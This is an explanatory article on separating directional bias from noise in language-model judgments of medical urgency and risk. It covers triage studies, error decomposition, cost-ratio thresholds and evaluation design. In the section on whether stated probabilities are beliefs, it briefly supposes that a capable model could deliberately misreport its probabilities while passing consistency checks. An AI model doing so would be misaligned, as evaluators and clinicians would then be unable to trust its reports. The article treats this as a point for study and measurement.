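# Directional bias and noise in AI judgments of risk and harm to people

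## How errors in judging harm divide into bias and noise

Directional bias and noise are two kinds of error in a set of judgments. A set has a directional bias when its errors lean one way on average, and it is noisy when judgments that should be the same differ. Statisticians and psychologists drew the distinction for measuring instruments and human professionals. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because people and institutions use them to rate how urgent a patient's symptoms are, how likely someone is to come to harm, and how well a person's life is going. Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, or chatbots that companies build from such models.

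Suppose that a man of 58 writes to a chatbot that he has had a tight feeling across his chest since lunch, that it eases when he sits down, and that he wonders whether to go to hospital. The chatbot may tell him to call an ambulance, to see a doctor within two days, or to take an antacid and wait. None of these replies states a probability. Each of them nevertheless makes sense only if a heart attack is more or less likely and if waiting would cost him more or less, so the advice carries a judgment of how much is at stake for him. (It also depends on a threshold, the estimated probability above which a system recommends action.)

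AI advice on hospital care can err toward too much care or too little. In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026) gave five AI set-ups 31 chest pain cases, 21 real and ten invented, and asked what level of hospital care each patient needed, from discharge up to intensive care. An emergency physician determined the correct answers by applying the hospital's own policy. GPT-5.5 without any reference documents chose too high a level in 22 cases and too low a level in 3. Set-ups that drew on guidelines or medical literature did better overall, but two of them tended to err the other way, with 6 errors upward and 14 downward. The error totals, 25 and 20, are fairly similar despite this difference in direction. GPT-5.5 would have put 77% of the patients on continuous heart monitoring or in intensive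 care, compared with 26% for the physician.

### Signed error and the error identity

Evaluators calculate a signed error by subtracting the reference label from the system's rating, so the sign shows the direction of the error. The reference label is the answer they score a judgment against, such as a consensus of clinicians or a recorded outcome. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) did this with 112 written psychiatric cases. They numbered four levels of urgency from 1 (routine care) to 4 (immediate emergency assessment), so a chatbot that answers 3 where the label is 2 has an error of +1. On this scale, a positive error is over-triage, a recommendation of more urgent care than the reference label, and a negative error is under-triage. Directional bias is the average signed error over many cases.

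Call the signed error on case *i* eᵢ and the average of all the errors b. Each error is then b plus a remainder, eᵢ − b. Squaring this sum and averaging over the cases leaves only two terms, because the remainders average zero and the cross term disappears:

mean squared error = b² + average of (eᵢ − b)² = bias² + variance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation dividing error into bias and noise is completely trivial yet extremely important, because under it noise is as large a problem as bias of the same size.

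Two invented systems show what the identity separates. Both rate the same ten cases on the four-level scale.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shifted system, rating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted system, error | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
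| Scattered system, rating | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Scattered system, error | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Every squared error in the table is 1, so both systems have a mean squared error of 1 and an accuracy of zero. The shifted system's error is all bias (1² + 0), while the scattered system's is all variance (0² + 1). Lowering every rating by one level would eliminate the shifted system's error but increase the scattered system's, because adding any constant c to the scattered system's ratings raises its mean squared error from 1 to 1 + c².

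All this assumes exact reference labels, but labels for harm and urgency are seldom exact. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their cases, two clinicians who saw the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time on average. If the people who set the labels are too cautious, a system that is equally cautious will appear unbiased. If their labels instead vary randomly around the correct level, independently of the system's errors, the measured error will have more variance but the measured bias will stay roughly the same.

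### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The variance in the identity combines several kinds of noise. Kahneman became interested in the subject at an insurance company, where executives expected two underwriters who priced the same case to differ by about 10% and the real figure was nearer 55%. His book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), divides such disagreement by its source. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain the division for doctors who outline tumours for radiation treatment. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another, which is level noise. Pattern noise arises when doctors respond differently to particular kinds of tumour, whatever their usual tendency. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue, and Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise.

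For language models it is convenient to keep occasion noise apart. The error of model *m* on case *c* in run *r* is then a sum of four parts:

error = b(c) + L(m) + P(m, c) + O(m, c, r)

Here b(c) is the average error of all the models on case c, and its average over cases is the directional bias of the whole group. L(m) is the amount by which model m rates everything higher or lower than the others do. P(m, c) is what model m adds or subtracts for case c in particular, and O(m, c, r) is the part of the error that changes each time someone asks the same question again.

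In the psychiatric test, the 15 chatbots averaged +0.47 urgency levels, so as a group they tended to overstate urgency. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged +0.35 and GPT-5.4 averaged +0.65, so their level terms, relative to the group average, are −0.12 and +0.18. The differences between models are far larger in other tasks. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate the same 189 interviews for depression. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%.

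Pattern noise means that models disagree about which cases are the serious ones. Two models with the same average rating may still rate the man with the tight chest differently, because one reacts to his age and the other to the feeling easing with rest. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on reliability, Kishore (2026) calls the level term the model's severity and describes the pattern term as the extent to which models reorder the items they rate. Kishore also warns that running one model repeatedly cannot reveal either term, because both stay the same on every run. A model can therefore appear highly consistent across repeated runs even though another, equally defensible model would have ranked the cases differently.

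Chatbots have occasion noise because they normally choose their words partly by chance. Kahneman told Frueh, in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, that algorithms are "noise-free" and give the same answer to the same problem twice, but this is true only of those that work like a fixed scoring formula. Heston's *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* found little sign of bias on average but a good deal of noise. ChatGPT-4's average scores closely followed two standard heart-risk scales, TIMI and HEART, but for a fixed score on those scales the model gave a different risk 45–48% of the time.

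Other tests have found very little variation between runs. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to the chatbots three times at a low-randomness setting and found agreement between runs of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found correlations above 0.99 between repeated runs of three older models playing economic games, and the models' behaviour stayed consistent at higher randomness settings. Run-to-run noise therefore has to be measured for each model and task. High agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy, since the chatbots in the psychiatric test gave nearly the same answers each time and still erred toward alarm.

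### When one model's level error becomes a bias

Kahneman and his co-authors had in mind organisations where many people do the same job. A patient in a large emergency department may see a cautious doctor or a relaxed one, and these differences partly cancel across the department. They don't cancel when people rely on a single chatbot. If GPT-5.4 rates psychiatric urgency 0.65 levels too high on average, everyone who brings it similar cases is subject to the same bias. In a comparison of 15 chatbots, part of this error was level noise, but for these users all of it is bias.

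In the formula, fixing the model turns L(m) into a constant, so it drops out of the variance and becomes part of the average error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise notes that in evaluation, more runs shrink the random components, but the contribution of the chosen model shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several models. Even then, a bias that all the models share remains. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, counts everything that stays with an evaluator as its bias and reserves "noise" for what changes from one judgment to the next. This usage differs from Kahneman's only in terminology, but the difference can mislead a reader who compares studies. For a single named model, the directional bias is the average of all its signed errors, including its level term.

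Such a bias could enter at more than one stage of a model's training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They usually train it further before release, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to give answers like the ones they prefer. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the bias comes either from the original text, which may be full of stories about mental health getting worse, or from later training that rewards caution. Testing finished chatbots cannot show which explanation is right.

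### Uniform shift and compression

Errors can be large and systematic in both directions even when their average is near zero. In a hypothetical example, five equally common groups of patients have true risks of some harm ranging from 10% to 90%. One system doubles everyone's odds. This is a uniform shift of 0.69 on the log-odds scale, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Another system moves every estimate halfway toward 50%. This is an example of compression, which overstates low risks and understates high ones.

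| True risk | Estimate with uniform shift | Error (points) | Estimate with compression | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | +8 | 30% | +20 |
| 30% | 46% | +16 | 40% | +10 |
| 50% | 67% | +17 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 82% | +12 | 60% | −10 |
| 90% | 95% | +5 | 70% | −20 |

The shifted estimates are about 12 percentage points too high on average. The compressed estimates have an average error of zero, although they are 20 points too low for the people in most danger and 20 points too high for those in least. That average depends on the mix of patients. If nine patients in ten belonged to the 10% group and the rest to the 90% group, the same compression would make the estimates 16 points too high on average. A system that looks unbiased on a test set with equal numbers of mild and severe cases can therefore overstate risk in an ordinary clinic, where most cases are mild.

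Something like compression appeared in ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses to 60 cases that clinicians had written. The product did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale, and it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. A referee called the pattern "central tendency bias" in the study's peer review file. However, the product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and failed on others such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so the errors were not a mechanical pull toward the middle. Part of the effect may also come from the scale itself, because ratings cannot go above the top level or below the bottom one, and errors at the ends can therefore only point inward. If a system strays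 one level up or down with equal chance and stops at the ends of a four-level scale, its ratings will average half a level too high at the bottom and half a level too low at the top, even though it has no tendency toward the middle.

Neither invented system in the table changes the order of the patients, so both have perfect discrimination, meaning that they rank higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. The usual measure of discrimination, which many papers call the AUC, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* considers every pair of one person who had the outcome and one who did not, and defines the measure as the proportion of pairs in which the person with the outcome received the higher predicted risk. Both systems lack calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration*,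 a guide for clinical prediction models, describes two separate checks. The first compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate to detect a general over- or underestimate. The second is the calibration slope, which has a target of 1 and rises above 1 when estimates are too moderate. The compressed system's average predicted risk would match the event rate, but its slope would be above 1.

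Lin's depression ratings show that two models can discriminate about equally well yet differ widely in calibration. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom screen positive on a standard questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24, including 8 false alarms, and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80, including 51 false alarms, and miss one.

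### Directional bias and unfair treatment of groups

People usually call an algorithm "biased" when it treats one group of people worse than another. Here, that is a difference in bias between groups, and it can occur with or without an overall directional bias. For example, a system that rates every patient one level too high has a bias of +1 but no gap between women and men. If it instead rated women half a level too high and men half a level too low, the gap would be one level, and the overall bias would be zero in a population with equal numbers of each.

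ChatGPT Health comes close to the first of these situations because its errors were large but did not detectably differ by group. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the researchers observed no significant effect of a patient's race or gender, although a null result from 60 cases does not rule out a small one. Lin's raters more often distorted the comparison between groups. Women in the study reported slightly more depression than men, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. Yet 16% of the 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring reversed the direction of the difference, and 14% produced a nominally significant difference that the self-reports did not contain.

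A group gap can also arise when a system ignores group membership. Under the compression in the table, a group whose members all face a 70% risk receives estimates 10 points too low, and a group whose members all face a 30% risk receives estimates 10 points too high. Applying the same rule to everyone shrinks the real difference between the groups from 40 points to 20 and understates the risk to the people in greater danger.

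## How a risk estimate becomes a recommendation

A recommendation combines an estimate of how likely a harm is with a judgment about which mistake would be worse. Suppose two chatbots both estimate an 8% chance that a man with a tight chest is having a heart attack. One tells him to call an ambulance, and the other tells him to see a doctor within two days. They differ in how they weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary trip to hospital. A chatbot can therefore give a cautious recommendation without overestimating the risk.

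Professionals can also respond differently to the same risk estimate. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three social workers who review the same evidence about a child and make the same assessment of risk. One refers the child, another decides to repeat the assessment, and the third dismisses the case.

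### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Call the cost of sending someone who does not need it C_FP, for "false positive", and the cost of keeping back someone who does C_FN, for "false negative". Sending the patient risks only a false alarm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Keeping the patient back risks only a missed case, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Sending is the cheaper choice when

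(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio R = C_FN / C_FP, because dividing the numerator and denominator by C_FP gives 1 / (1 + R).

| Cost ratio (missed case : false alarm) | Act when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100:1 | 1/101, or 1% |
| 10:1 | 1/11, or 9% |
| 5:1 | 1/6, or 17% |
| 1:1 | 1/2, or 50% |
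| 1:5 | 5/6, or 83% |
| 1:10 | 10/11, or 91% |
| 1:100 | 100/101, or 99% |

If a chatbot treats missing an emergency as 10 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, its threshold for sending one is 1/11, or about 9%, so it would narrowly decide against an ambulance for a man with an 8% risk. At 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and it would send one.

Medicine has long had this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would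 accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, the 3% threshold that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence sets for urgent cancer referral implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

The rule assumes that the probability and the consequences are independent, but Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this can fail. When a patient has already had a blood clot in a vein, doctors may define the disease as a further clot, which is also the harm that treatment should prevent. The harm then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the consequences. A phrase like "needs emergency care" can raise a similar problem, because whether a patient needs such care already depends partly on how bad it would be to wait.

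### The ROC curve and the criterion

A threshold works only as well as the risk ranking it is applied to, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how good that ranking is. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the cases by estimated risk and lowers the threshold step by step from the top. At each step, the evaluator plots the hit rate (the share of real emergencies above the threshold) against the false alarm rate (the share of other cases above it). High thresholds give points at the bottom left of the plot, where the system sends almost nobody, and low thresholds give points at the top right. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination without depending on any particular threshold.

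Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, makes a similar division at a single point on the curve. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, is how far apart the system places the two kinds of case. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the system requires before it acts. A system that catches 84% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 16% of other cases has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. The d′ is also about 2 for a system that catches 98% with 50% false alarms and for one that catches 50% with 2% false alarms, but their criteria are about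 −1 and about +1, respectively. The literature calls a positive criterion conservative because it means reluctance to act, although in triage that reluctance is the less cautious tendency.

Two language models can have nearly equal accuracy and opposite criteria for acting. Dong and colleagues cite a test of when a model should call an outside software tool, in which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Dong and colleagues' own test asked 44 open models whether using a household or industrial device was wise in a given situation. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. Reversing the question so that "No" meant acting showed that some of the apparent caution was a preference for answering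 "No". Four models had a strong preference of this kind and a criterion close to neutral.

Among doctors, readiness to act can be more stable than the ability to discriminate. Kostopoulou and colleagues had earlier tested 165 British general practitioners twice, about a year apart, on invented patients with two different kinds of possible cancer. The doctors' discrimination did not correlate between the two tests, but their readiness to refer did. In the newer study, 200 practitioners saw an algorithm's risk estimate for each patient. How much they valued the benefits of referral still predicted whom they referred, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken that influence, so doctors given the same estimate still had different thresholds for referral.

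The threshold may also depend on the setting. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency doctors' choices in a simulation with their records of transferring injured patients. Among doctors who saw many severe injuries, sensitivity in the two settings correlated moderately (0.46). Across all 38 doctors, the correlation between thresholds was 0.22 and not statistically significant. A threshold measured on written cases may therefore not hold in practice, for doctors or for AI systems.

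### Recovering cost ratios from triage decisions

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the threshold rule to 1,248 case variants: 960 from the test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, and 288 based on textbook cases. Each case had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether the text included a cue that might anchor the judgment. The study tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash. Each model ran at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

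The model gave its estimates and decisions about patients in separate queries. One patient, for example, was a 58-year-old ex-smoker who had passed painless red urine once that morning and felt fine. In one query, which didn't mention costs, the model gave the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed to be in the emergency room now. In another, it answered YES or NO to whether the patient should go. Seven further versions of the decision query each stated one of the cost ratios in the table above. In the 10:1 version, missing an emergency had a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit had a cost of 1, and the model was instructed to minimise the expected cost.

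To recover the ratio implied by a model's answers, Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic model of its decisions to its own stated probabilities. With two possible actions, the general form is

Pr(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − p) × C_FP − p × C_FN])

so that a YES becomes more likely as sending the patient saves more in expected cost. The two answers are equally likely exactly at the threshold. If a model's answers switch from mostly NO to mostly YES at a stated probability of 25%, the implied cost ratio is 75/25, or 3:1. Only the ratio is recoverable, because larger costs combined with more random choices would produce the same answers.

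The models ranked the cases well. For the primary analysis, Yamin and colleagues excluded cases in which doctors had been unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a prompt appointment. That left 576 variants, 64 of them emergencies, and the four models in the main comparison had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers used all 1,248 variants and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies, the same models' AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94. However, the primary figures rest on only four written emergency cases, with 16 variants each, while the wider analysis draws on 40.

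When not told how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, every model behaved as if the missed emergency were worse, but how much worse varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that adopts a model without stating its priorities therefore accepts a weighting that it did not choose and probably does not know.

Stating a ratio usually moved the decisions in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions when reasoning was off or minimal. Both Claude models shifted their decisions in the right direction at every setting, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1. They may have followed the instruction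 only partly. Or their reported probabilities may be more moderate than the estimates behind their decisions, which would make their switching points look too close to 50% even if they followed the instruction exactly.

Most of the models gave probabilities that matched the clinicians' labels poorly, even when they ranked cases well, and the weaker ones kept their estimates within a narrow range. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports the converse problem, that models with different combinations of sensitivity and bias can have indistinguishable calibration scores. Yamin and colleagues note that a threshold chosen on cases reviewed by local doctors can offset a consistent miscalibration, as long as the ranking remains informative.

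### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

In the primary analysis, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of other cases. The other model families in the main comparison, without being told how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, caught 94–100%, with false alarm rates of 12–28%. Every model in that comparison ranked the cases well, including GPT-5-mini, on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference to implicit priorities. On their reading, ChatGPT Health could largely tell which patients were in danger but required too high a probability before sending them to hospital. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%.

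They also point out a gap that no single threshold can explain. At the product's false alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the product did. A rough calculation suggests the gap is large. On an ROC curve of the standard shape with an AUC of 0.95, a false alarm rate of 10% corresponds to a hit rate of about 85%, which is 37 points above the product's. GPT-5-mini's actual curve may not have this shape, and the gap was much smaller on the wider set of cases. By this calculation, though, the gap accounts for more of the shortfall in the primary analysis than the threshold does.

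The effect of the stated ratios suggests the same thing. Lowering a threshold on a fixed ranking normally adds some false alarms, but GPT-5-mini's gain in the primary analysis added none. The curve may simply be steep at that point, which can easily happen with only four emergencies. Or the explicit instruction may have made the model's decisions follow its estimates more closely, which would improve its consistency as well as change its priorities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have acted on one consistent set of costs. With so few written cases, a product that regularly misjudged two of the four emergencies would also catch about half of them, whatever its general threshold.

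The study shows convincingly that stated priorities can change what a capable model recommends, but it is weaker evidence that priorities caused most of this product's errors. The product's published decisions agreed best with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which supports the comparison but does not make the two systems the same. Nobody can now settle the question by experiment, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

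### Whether a stated probability is a belief

The method assumes that the probability a model reports is the one that guides its decisions. A chatbot produces that probability as text, like any other answer, and could in principle make its decisions by a different process. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that need no assumption about how bad the model considers each kind of error. The first, sufficiency, requires that if the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, also knowing its decision should not help predict the true diagnosis. The second, monotonicity, requires that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift toward actions that are more worthwhile when the patient is ill.

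The two tests covered four model set-ups and four diagnostic tasks, which were heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations failed the strict test of sufficiency, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for the much weaker Llama-4 Scout. In nine combinations, choices rose clearly with stated risk, as the monotonicity test requires, and only one, Llama on fever, violated it outright. Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes the probabilities it reports, because a sufficiently capable model could deliberately misreport them and still pass.

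Newer models come closer to working from a single probability estimate. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision under a stated threshold, cost ratio or bet. They then tested whether one inferred number per case could predict the answers. For the most capable models, that number ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons, and the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models did worse, and their thresholds changed with the wording. They often needed a higher probability to act when the question presented the same costs as a bet.

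Small models' estimates can also change with the stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six models of up to 12 billion parameters for a probability, then gave them the same evidence with costs attached. The models changed their probabilities once the costs appeared, and they also chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. This is a practical reason to ask about risk in a separate conversation, as the triage study did.

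Asking a model for its cost ratio is no substitute for inferring the ratio from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues compared the two on a diagnostic task. Combined with the models' own probabilities, the reported ratios predicted 24–58% of decisions, depending on the model, against 61–82% for the inferred ratios. The study also found that probabilities and costs are hard to adjust separately. When the researchers supplied the true probability of disease, the models not only replaced their own estimates with it but also became less willing to defer a diagnosis, as if the costs had changed too.

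A model's internal states may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had six open base models and their further-trained versions judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in reverse. A shift in criterion could not have caused this, because it affects every text alike and leaves their order unchanged. The task is very different from triage, but it shows that a model can answer poorly even when it has the relevant information.

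### Why decisions alone cannot separate bias from cost

The threshold 1 / (1 + R) has log-odds of −ln R. Suppose that a system shifts every risk estimate by b on the log-odds scale and then applies the rule. It acts when

log-odds of the true risk + b + ln R > 0

The bias adds to the logarithm of the cost ratio, so doubling everyone's odds has the same effect on decisions as doubling the weight on missed cases. The four invented systems below all send the same patients to hospital.

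| System | Effect on the true odds | Cost ratio | Its own estimate when it starts to act | True risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 10:1 | 9% | 9% |
| B | doubles them | 5:1 | 17% | 9% |
| C | multiplies them by ten | 1:1 | 50% | 9% |
| D | halves them | 20:1 | 5% | 9% |

System C greatly exaggerates risk and puts no extra weight on missed cases, while system D understates risk and puts a very heavy weight on them. Their recommendations can be the same, so a log of them would not show how the systems differ. Compression can go undetected for the same reason, as can any other distortion that still ranks patients correctly by risk. Economists call this an identification problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that any belief can represent the same choices if the utilities (the values placed on outcomes) change to compensate. *Belief identification with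 state-dependent utilities* (2022) likewise concludes that ordinary choice data cannot identify beliefs.

Two further kinds of data can distinguish the systems. The first is each system's stated probabilities, collected separately from its decisions. These show the probability at which the system changes its recommendation, and therefore how heavily it weighs missed harms against false alarms. The second is outcomes or reference labels, which show whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low. The triage study had both, and its results show why both are necessary. GPT-5-mini gave extra weight to missed emergencies relative to its own estimates, while ChatGPT Health looked strongly averse to unnecessary visits when measured against clinicians' labels. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT Health worked from risk estimates that were too low, or if its undisclosed instructions changed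 how it weighed the two errors.

Stated probabilities do not solve the problem if they are consistently higher or lower than the estimates that drive the decisions. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities in the revealed-preference study, the recovered ratios barely changed. But random noise largely averages out over many cases, while a consistent shift remains. If a model decides like system A but reports doubled odds, an evaluator will mistake it for system B. Lowering its reported probabilities would then improve their calibration without changing any recommendations. The reverse mistake is also possible. In the triage experiment, YES always meant going to hospital, so a preference for the word YES would look like a high cost ratio.

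A model's decisions at several stated cost ratios offer a partial check on the risk estimate it acts on. If it sends a patient at 10:1 but not at 5:1, that estimate lies between 9% and 17%, even if the model reports a different number. Comparing such ranges with outcomes would show whether the estimate is biased. The check works only if the model applies the stated ratio accurately. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the strongest models came close to doing this, but the smaller ones did not.

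## How to measure a directional shift apart from noise

An evaluator has to establish that a system's errors tend in one direction before asking why it recommends too much or too little care. A few alarming answers cannot show this, because a system with only random errors will also produce some. The evaluator needs many ratings of the same cases under varied conditions to see which differences average out and which remain.

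### Designing the test

A basic test has five steps.

1. Choose the cases and fix their reference labels before any system rates them. Include cases from every level of the scale.
2. Write several paraphrases of the question that all ask for the same judgment.
3. Give every case to every model in every wording, and repeat each combination several times.
4. Subtract the label from each rating. Report the average signed error and the average absolute error, both overall and at each level of the scale.
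5. Estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

With 100 cases, five models, four wordings and five runs, the design requires 10,000 ratings. Statisticians call it "crossed" because every model rates every case in every wording, so no model gets an easier set of cases than another. The psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which reported signed and absolute errors by urgency level and checked repeated runs, is a good template for most of these steps.

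The signed and absolute averages together show how much of the error is in each direction. If both are 0.4 levels, every error is upward. If the signed average is +0.4 and the absolute average is 0.9, upward errors contribute 0.65 to the absolute average and downward errors contribute 0.25, so the system tends to overstate risk but also often understates it.

Paraphrases must not change the task. In one test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, four wordings of a multiple-choice exam gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained less than 3% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, mostly because the answer format was broken.

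Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduces noise but can also shift the average, as Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, so that it is right two thirds of the time on average. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, so it is right on three quarters of the questions. Similarly, a model that sends a patient to hospital in 60% of runs would send that patient every time at zero temperature. Evaluators should therefore test a system at the settings its users will have.

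### A crossed model of the errors

The formula in the first section divided an error into parts for the case, the model, the combination of the two, and the run. Adding a term for paraphrases, and separating the overall average from the differences between cases, gives

error = b + K(c) + L(m) + P(m, c) + Q(q) + O

where c is the case, m the model and q the wording. Every term except b averages zero. The values below are invented, for ratings on a four-level scale.

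| Term | Meaning | Value | Bias or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | average error over everything | +0.3 (squared, 0.09) | directional bias |
| K(c) | error that all the models share on a case | variance 0.10 | neither: the bias differs between cases |
| L(m) | one model rates everything higher or lower | variance 0.04 | level noise |
| P(m, c) | one model over- or underrates a particular case | variance 0.12 | pattern noise |
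| Q(q) | one wording raises or lowers every rating | variance 0.01 | noise |
| O | what remains, including differences between runs | variance 0.08 | mostly occasion noise |

The six numbers add up to a mean squared error of 0.44, and the bias makes up about a fifth of it. The model term has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a model one standard deviation above the average has a bias of +0.5, and a model one standard deviation below has a bias of +0.1.

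Subtracting the labels from the ratings changes what the case term means. An evaluator analyzing raw ratings hopes to find large differences between cases, since some patients really are sicker than others. After the labels are subtracted, a large case term means that the models share mistakes on particular cases, and averaging over more models will not remove them.

The choice of model often matters more than anything else in the design. *Hidden Measurement Error* analysed 141 pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's answer, which three language models judged to be safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. These shares depend on the task, but a test that reruns a single judge would miss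 the largest sources of variance. The study also tested judgments of which chatbot answers people prefer. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average of all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because more data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result of a single set-up.

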